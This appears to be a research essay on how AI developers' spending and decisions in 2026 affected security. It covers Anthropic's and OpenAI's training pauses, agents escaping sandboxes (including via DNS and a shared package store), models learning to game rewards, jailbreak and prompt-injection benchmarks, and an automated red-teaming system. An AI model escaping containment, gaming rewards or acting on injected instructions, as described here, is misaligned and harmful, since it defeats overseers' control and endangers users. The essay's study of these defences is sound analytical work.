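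Much of the teams' work was ordinary maintenance. They reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. They retired old configurations and shared internal services, tightened the sandboxes, and logged more activity on each machine. The faults they fixed are close to those the organisational view predicts at a fast-growing company. Retiring shared services looks especially sensible in hindsight, since OpenAI's agents escaped that summer through a shared package store.

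The engineers' pay was probably the smallest part of the cost. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, 150 engineers cost about $19 million for three months, or a few hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A delay in growth could have cost far more. The company's twelvefold annual growth is about 5 per cent a week, so if the freeze on new features had pushed this growth back by a week, third-quarter revenue would have been about $800 million lower. Customers could still buy the existing models, so nobody outside the company knows whether the freeze delayed growth.

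Anthropic also slowed some of its research directly. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks a model practises on and the programs that score its answers. Staff had been creating tasks faster than they could check them. The freeze lasted about a month, and Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems such as broken set-ups and opportunities to cheat. It returned them to training only after staff fixed them.

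This work mainly concerned the models' behaviour, but it also affects security. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which models could cheat, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. A month spent repairing training tasks may therefore make a model easier to contain. But the repairs were incomplete, partly because some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

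The April effort missed the tests in which models practise hacking, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually an automated system reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The controls from the April effort mostly protect Anthropic's own systems, but the faulty test set-ups belonged to Irregular, and contractors had accessed Mythos that April through a vendor's platform. More engineers would have helped little unless someone had assigned them to examine the vendors.

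After discovering the test incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. Some of those parts were still on hold at the end of August. Testing also takes longer than it did, because outside testers now have to confirm that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation, let the model try to escape from it under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved.

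Anthropic calls the April effort proactive. It began within days of the accidental release of Claude Code's source, which may have helped persuade managers, but Anthropic attributes the decision to the growing use of agents. The effort started more than three months before the company learned what its models had done in tests. The hospitals Kwon and Johnson studied did better when they invested early, and by that standard Anthropic acted sooner than OpenAI, although too narrowly.

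### Isolated networks and the July 2027 target

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates, includes more demanding measures. One goal was to find out whether the company could do its research under extreme security, including on an isolated network. On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it preferred to use the people and resources for more ordinary improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

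In October Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under such isolated conditions and run work in it to measure the loss of productivity. It had put little effort into the matching physical security, "in favor of other work". Anthropic did not publish the measured loss, which would be the best available evidence of how much isolation slows work. Despite its doubts in May, Anthropic continued the project. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon and had begun to put other controls from the prototype into regular use.

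Anthropic wants to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of ordinary improvements by 1 July 2027. It reasons, as in Varian's weakest-link model, that a company has to get many small things right. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to the list, because it was building more data centres of its own.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, its models could do the work of large, first-rate research teams or greatly accelerate it. The company expects to have met most of the goals on its roadmap by then, but the main security goal is not due until months later, and a lack of money is not the reason. If the forecast is right, Anthropic may have models that are much more valuable to a thief before it has met that goal.

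### OpenAI's pauses after July 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, safer way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI said meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

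OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. Many training runs and tests of Astra, its next major model, remained paused until staff could move them to better-protected systems, and staff moved safety research first.

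The slowdown delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also described the safeguards for the model's release. By 11 September Siddiqui was writing about the launch as a past event. Two weeks may have been enough to fix the most urgent problems, but OpenAI gave up little of its schedule, since it released its most dangerous model within a month of announcing the slowdown.

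On 20 September another agent got out while working on a training task that involved searching for information. It used a gap in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the work stopped. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

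| Period in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until each team met its exit criteria |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month |
| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied, with some still paused in mid-August |
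| From late July | Anthropic | Hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Briefly for some, several weeks for others |
| Announced in August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. After July, it had closed many of the routes to the internet but kept some for measurements, logs and logins, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. OpenAI then used a great deal of computing power to have its own agents attack the remaining connections, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes agents that escaped from hardened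 virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs on them.

These findings support both views of security. Only a company with a lot of spare computing power could have tested its defences so thoroughly. But OpenAI had left the connections open because they were convenient for research, and it cut the frontier training environment off from the internet only after a second escape.

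### New powers to stop work

OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing work, but in September the work continued for two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. Giving staff the authority to stop a run, which is important in the organisational view, is of little use if the kill switch does not work.

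OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research work, on 9 November and discussed it again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Once someone orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The order takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the experiment forgot to include a way to stop it. Stopping is not immediate because computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

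The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. If Control Room had existed on 20 September and staff had ordered a stop as soon as one of them looked at the alert, the agent would have been online for less than 20 minutes after its first message. If they had argued about the alert for two hours, Control Room would have saved almost no time.

OpenAI also decided that if Control Room breaks down, research using frontier models should stop producing output. An ordinary fault in the safety system can therefore interrupt the company's most valuable research. Microsoft made the opposite choice in 2021, when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after an outage. OpenAI's design is one of the clearest signs that the company will now accept delay for the sake of security, provided that managers keep it in place after the first expensive false alarm.

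A model now also needs to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI's earlier *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation, as an aspiration.

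OpenAI applies its strictest isolation only during the research stage. When employees start using a new model for daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and monitors every frontier model at this stage, but it relies more on the model behaving well than it does during research. Using new models also helps employees work faster, and cutting the models off from the code would remove much of that benefit.

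### Whether money or willingness is scarcer

Only a rich company has 150 product engineers to reassign. A start-up with 20 engineers that stopped adding features for two months might lose its customers and then its funding, while Anthropic could keep selling the models it already had. OpenAI could likewise go 11 days without training its most capable models. Wealth helps a company survive a slowdown, an advantage that the Gordon–Loeb formula leaves out.

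Anthropic and OpenAI had the money for these security measures before they decided to adopt them. The engineers Anthropic reassigned in April had been building products, and the company could have moved them in January. OpenAI could have paid for offline training long before September. Both companies redirected people and computers when their managers changed their minds about the danger.

If Anthropic had started earlier, it might have been able to hire security engineers instead of drawing on its product teams. Recruiting them takes months, and they then need time to learn systems that the existing staff already knew. A developer can buy much of its defence if it sees a threat a year ahead, but with only a month's notice it has to take people away from other work. Stein-Perlman's complaint that developers were not preparing for SL5 early enough is partly about this difference.

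According to Anthropic's roadmap, most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer, although the company still had a year of security improvements ahead and had postponed its test of isolated networks because it was short of staff. It could perhaps have kept the product engineers on security for longer, though they may not have had the right skills for the remaining work, and adding people to a complicated project can slow it down. Still, for a company this rich, the limit on security work seems to have been how much other work managers were willing to interrupt.

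A poorer developer facing the same threat would be a better test, but none has published an account as detailed as these two. Both accounts also come from the companies themselves, which have an incentive to make their sacrifices sound large.

### The pull of competition

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a roadmap, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review.

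Anthropic narrowed its safety pledge mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

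The argument against pausing is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A developer that stops for a year may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over how others behave, but a few weeks of repairs are unlikely to have such effects. The argument is also weaker for security than for other kinds of safety, because a developer that hurries ahead with poor defences may lose its lead to someone who steals the model, and the thief may have weaker protections than any of the developer's rivals.

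Some critics thought the change showed that developers' promises were worthless. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. About six weeks later, the company stopped work on most new product features. That is evidence against the prediction, though Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long. Under a binding commitment, its security staff would have known in advance that certain findings would stop work, without having to persuade anyone.

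Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that it is still racing. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that rival developers might coordinate a voluntary pause, though agreement could be difficult.

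In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that Anthropic would adopt without waiting for its rivals. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei conceded that this was much shorter than the 60 days or more he discussed in the same essay. The delay gives staff some time to study a new model, but it is about half as long as Anthropic's freeze on training tasks that April.

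## Whether deployed AI systems are safer when the developer is richer

Isolated networks and slower training protect a developer's own computers, but a customer's security also depends on the model's safeguards, the host and the customer's own choices. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters around it. The host, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a small reseller, runs the model and can see everything customers send. The customer connects the model to its email, files and software, and decides what the model may do with them. A bank that pays for the model with the best safeguards can still lose its data if it uses an insecure host or lets the model email anyone.

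Two AI systems can be equally capable and have very different defences, because the safeguards a developer adds are separate from the model itself. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. The two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 comes with filters that block more.

### Hours to break one model, minutes to break another

AISI, the British body that tests frontier models, measures a model's safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the newer system. Both tests concerned biological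 weapons, one of the subjects developers guard most heavily. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into building and testing them.

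That is an expert judgement, since UK AISI did not publish what each company spent, but one comparison supports it well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards on other harmful subjects. The developer's wealth and the model's intelligence were the same in both cases, but the developer had done different amounts of work on each subject. Between developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it also depends on the attackers, who keep improving. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

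The best comparison between developers is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California. The researchers ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four developers in June and July 2026. They divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and had an experienced attacker design another 500. The attacks sought answers to 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. To save money, they tried each attack on a few requests first and tested only the promising attacks further. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one of the five fields.

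| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attempts does not prove that none exists. If 0.3 per cent of such attacks worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no successful ones about 5 per cent of the time (0.997^1000). The true rate for Claude and GPT is therefore very probably below 0.3 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for Grok.

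A richer developer does not always deploy a safer system. Google makes far more money than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet FAR.AI could break Google's model for under $300. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class, and other developers already run publicly described defences against it. FAR.AI also says that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, which Google could have afforded. A start-up might not be able to afford it, but all four developers in the comparison are rich, so it doesn't show whether poorer developers deploy less safe systems.

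Grok's results also suggest that the developer's attention matters, because SpaceXAI seems to have been able to improve Grok's defenses in a subject when it worked on them. Ten of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology against the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

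The table gives only a partial ranking. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, such as the one AISI announced in February, which are the most likely to work on Claude and GPT. Their automated scoring missed about 24 per cent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. The results also don't show how much safeguards hinder legitimate users. All 360 requests were harmful, so a model that refused every question would have had a perfect score. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, calls Anthropic's biology filters "draconian". A developer that blocks less may be careless or unwilling to turn away biologists, and a bigger security budget would not settle that choice.

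### Competitions in prompt injection

Unlike jailbreaks, which mostly endanger other people, prompt injection endangers the customer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest early test, a public competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a shop or a clinic. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked 27 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for instructions typed into the chat.

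Larger models were not consistently more secure. Zou and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Using more computing power for reasoning before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all. A developer can therefore spend a great deal on larger models or longer reasoning without making its systems much safer for customers.

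Those models are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer competition that tested 13 models in 41 settings. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack the models, using only hidden instructions. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 2025 ones because the task was different.

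A developer's wealth was again a poor guide to the safety of its deployed systems. The researchers took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them all on every model, including the ones each attack had originally beaten. Of these attacks, 51 per cent worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5. For Kimi K2 Thinking, from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot, the figure was 30 per cent, although the model could not be run on the tests that required looking at a screen.

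Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did much better, with only 16 per cent of the same attacks succeeding. Some of that improvement may be because nobody had developed attacks specifically for it. But attacks that work on one model often work on others, so Google had probably also strengthened its defences.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. As in AISI's data, capability explained about a tenth of the variation, and with only 13 models even that could easily be chance. Size did seem to help among Anthropic's models. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on Opus, 1.0 per cent on the mid-sized Sonnet and 1.3 per cent on the small Haiku. Opus is also the most expensive of the three to use, so in this case the customer's spending buys some protection.

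The competition has a conflict of interest. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and those companies and Amazon helped design the settings. Their involvement might have given their models an advantage over Google's, but participants did not know which model they were attacking, and Amazon's models did badly.

A low success rate also gives less protection than it seems to. At 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200). At 8.5 per cent, 11 attempts give about the same chance. The competition made each attempt easier, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A criminal without these advantages can still make thousands of attempts by sending the same malicious email to different companies.

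### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's models are among the hardest to break in all these tests, and the company has spent heavily on its biological-weapons filters. But for eleven months, until April 2026, a single setting turned those filters off on its vendors' platforms. The same setting also turned off the logging of what the filters would have caught.

Misusing the model there would not have required a jailbreak. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of people with access could hold open-ended conversations with it. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired such a person to test the model's defences, which would have given them enough access to misuse it.

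Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter stops 99 per cent of the dangerous requests it sees, but 5 per cent of all requests bypass it. About 6 per cent of dangerous requests then get through, instead of 1 per cent. If the company spends a fortune to halve the filter's error rate, the total falls only to about 5.5 per cent. An attacker who knows which platform has no filter can also use that platform every time. thezvi likewise says that if someone told him they had got past Anthropic's filters, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route the filters didn't cover.

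The fault resembles the expired certificate at Equifax, which caused an expensive inspection device to pass traffic through for months without inspecting it. Both companies had paid for the protection and did not notice that it had stopped working. A daily test message that the filter should block, sent on each platform, would have exposed Anthropic's fault within a day and cost almost nothing.

Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed the fault partly so that other developers would check for it. Its rivals have not disclosed similar faults, which may mean that their filters were all working or that none of them had checked.

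### What computing power bought

Anthropic produced some of the best evidence for the budget view in 2026. From 20 April to 11 September, it paid outside researchers to look for jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters. It also built an automated attacker and tested it on the same 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filter. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months.

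In November Anthropic published more detail about the system, which is called Anvil and runs on Claude. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that human testers in one bounty programme spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil also got past the safeguards against hacking in all 24 combinations of task and model that Anthropic tried, in between half an hour and three and a half hours. In a third test, it needed 435 requests to find a way to make a model leak a substantial part of its private reasoning, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

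Anthropic had depended on outsiders for much of the work of finding new jailbreaks. In August, thezvi judged from Anthropic's risk report that AISI was much better at this than the company's other sources. Two months later, Anthropic could do much of this work with its own model and computers. Few companies have a model that good or the spare computing power to run it this way.

However, Anvil finds holes in filters but does not fix them. It succeeded in every combination, so all the filters it attacked could still be broken. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. If that is right, Anvil makes customers safer as long as Anthropic repairs the filters before anyone else finds the same holes. But other people can automate attacks too, as FAR.AI did. Anthropic also designed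 the comparison and judged the results itself, so an outside test would be more convincing.

For Anvil to find the missing filters, somebody at Anthropic would first have had to think of testing the vendors' platforms, because attacking the filters that worked would not have revealed the missing ones. The company could pay for a better attacker than any human team, but it still needed a complete list of the places where its models were running.

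Another improvement, a safe and reliable way for researchers to tell developers about jailbreaks they find, needs far less money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that none exists. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which would benefit from one, but developers would benefit too, because they would receive for free some of the findings they now pay for.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Many attacks on customers have little to do with how well a model refuses. In March 2026, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's Codex, which connects to customers' code on GitHub. Apostol (2026) explains in *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* that OpenAI had not properly checked one piece of text that Codex received along with a customer's code, so an attacker could hide a command in it and steal the customer's GitHub credentials.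 The flaw affected several versions of Codex, and OpenAI has fixed all of them.

Programmers have known for decades that they need to check such text. OpenAI had plenty of money to do so and could have used its own models to look for the mistake. Anthropic's products have had flaws too. Apostol mentions one in Claude.ai, the company's chat service, in which prompt injection could be combined with other weaknesses to extract data.

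These cases show that having a lot of money has not been enough to keep familiar mistakes out of products that companies release and change quickly. This doesn't mean that rich developers write worse software than poor ones, because rich developers' products have more users, so more researchers examine them, and a flaw in an obscure company's agent may never make the news.

The customer also affects how much harm such a flaw does. OpenAI can fix Codex, but the customer decides which code to connect it to. That choice determines whether a thief with stolen credentials can reach one project or all the code the company has written.

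### Hosts that leak what customers send

Customers who use a model through another company's computers have to trust that company with everything they type. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos tested whether that trust was justified by planting unique web links and passwords in about two million prompts. It sent each link or password to only one place, so any use of it would mean that someone had read that prompt.

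The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been copying data inside three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. At one host, the thief took every request Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, including some that the host had rejected before they reached a model, which suggests that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems and were almost certainly stolen too.

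Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the host from storing them. Even if the host complies, an intruder who copies the requests on their way in can keep them. Dragos also found that customers' data could be collected without a break-in. On one marketplace, individuals offered models at the lowest prices and recorded what customers sent them. A Chinese AI developer opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. It also opened links in prompts sent to American hosts that resell its models. The privacy setting gave these companies' customers little protection, much like the security products that some hospitals may have bought for show.

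The marketplace sellers give some support to the budget view, since a customer who chooses the cheapest host may be giving up data in exchange for the low price. The three break-ins do not show that small hosts leak more than large ones, and the method only catches thieves who use what they steal. A patient spy at a richer host would have left the bait alone and gone undetected. But almost any host could afford to plant bait in its own systems, and if the three victims had done so, they might have noticed the theft themselves.

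OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed the three from its platform. It also withdrew 125 connections from its zero-retention option and told the customers who might be affected. It says nobody broke into its own systems. Its response is the kind of control over vendors that the organisational view recommends, although it came after months of theft.

### What customers allow their agents to do

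Agents are spreading quickly among ordinary organisations. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one part of the business and 62 per cent were experimenting with agents. There is much less evidence on what those agents are allowed to do. Companies that know less about AI are unlikely to be more careful than the developers, which have had incidents of their own. An OpenAI employee had connected a programming agent to the company's main code store, and old instructions at Anthropic started agents with their permission checks turned off.

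In one test from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden instructions in a marketing message tell the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant can read emails but not change them, the notice stays unread in the inbox, but the assistant could still omit it from the summary. Limiting permissions therefore reduces the damage without making the model harder to fool.

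Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted material away from the part of the system that decides its next step. They argue that better training alone is not enough, partly because the attacks that beat the strongest model also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others. A customer who switches developers may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attack.

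Setting permissions well takes staff time. A large company can afford a team to do it, but it also has more agents, more old accounts and more departments that want exceptions. A small firm with one agent may need only an afternoon to decide which files the agent should be able to access. In both, somebody has to accept that the agent will sometimes stop to ask for permission, an inconvenience that leads people to grant broad access.

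Attackers can also steal customers' accounts or keys. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer's own systems and staff, and caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time. Partly for this reason, it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Keeping the data helps a developer with good analysts detect attacks that no single request would reveal. But a thief who breaks into the developer's systems could find a month of the customer's prompts there, so a customer who agrees to this relies even more on the developer's security.

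## Whether resisting states requires government help and rules

Developers and customers can fix most of the weaknesses described so far themselves. People who hold the third view of AI security doubt that this would be enough against a foreign intelligence service, because they think a hostile state will eventually get into any company it wants to badly enough. They conclude that developers need their own governments to provide help that no company can buy and to set rules that make every developer accept the cost of strong defences.

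### What a state has that a company lacks

Money is the weakest part of the argument that developers need government help to resist states. RAND put the budget for the largest state operations at up to $1 billion, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit in September 2026. Defending is harder than attacking, because a company has to guard every site all year while a state can choose when to attack. Even so, the richest developers could match what a state spends on an attack, though they would find it much harder to match its secrets and its power over people.

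A state can collect zero-days for years and keep them for an important target. To illustrate with invented chances per layer, suppose the state has a 50 per cent chance of holding a flaw that gets through any given layer of a company's defence. If the layers are independent, it gets through the four that RAND requires at SL4 about 6 per cent of the time, and through the eight at SL5 0.4 per cent of the time. If a better stockpile raises the chance to 90 per cent per layer, those figures become 66 and 43 per cent. A developer can hunt for flaws with its own models, but it can't tell which ones a foreign agency already holds. Its own government may know about some of them. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying.

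States can also recruit insiders in ways that companies struggle to detect. An intelligence agency can threaten an engineer's relatives abroad, or spend years getting its own agent hired. A developer can check a CV and call former employers, but it has no access to intelligence files.

Here, though, the company's own decisions may matter more than government help. Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether Anthropic's security policy left out thousands of insiders or far fewer, and the number greatly affects the risk. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a one-in-2,000 chance of helping a foreign state in a given year. With 2,000 such people, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. Government vetting that halves each person's risk would lower that chance to 39 per cent. Cutting access to 50 people, without vetting, would lower it to 2.5 per cent.

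States also have growing reasons to steal from AI developers. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, points out that a thief with these discoveries could in theory read a great deal of sensitive Western data, including encrypted messages that foreign agencies have already collected and stored. Stealing a model's weights also becomes comparatively attractive as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, according to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August risk report.

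The arguments for government help and for rules are separate, so someone can accept one and reject the other. Help would give a developer things it cannot get for itself, such as warnings based on secret intelligence. Rules would address security measures that a developer could buy but doesn't, because much of the harm from a secret theft falls on other people.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

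The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the paper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the companies' security spending did not match the dangers they describe. Mehta reports that she said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

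The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems. It added that it limits what it says publicly about its defences to avoid helping attackers, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a later version of the Reuters story. RAND did not respond to Reuters.

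Anthropic's objection is fair if the question is whether its security is just above or just below SL3. An outside assessor can interview former staff and read what the company publishes, but can't count the copies of the weights or test whether a control works. The objection is little evidence that Anthropic has reached SL4, because the company says it can't yet stop the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

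If the rating is right, it reflects a lack of effort more than a limit on what companies can do. In 2024 RAND thought developers would need the national-security community's help to reach SL5, but SL3 mostly requires familiar measures and the will to put up with them. A company below SL3 can therefore still do more alone. Rosen's suggestions to the *Financial Times* included isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. A company can do all three without a government, though they slow research. She also wanted the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, which would matter more once the ordinary work was done. The December report therefore supports Neuberger's call for rules more strongly than it supports the claim that companies are helpless on their own.

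### What Anthropic protects its weights against

Anthropic has published more than most developers about the limits of its defences. Its main security standard, ASL-3, is the company's own and differs from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 should protect model weights against most attackers outside governments, including criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company from that claim, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources.

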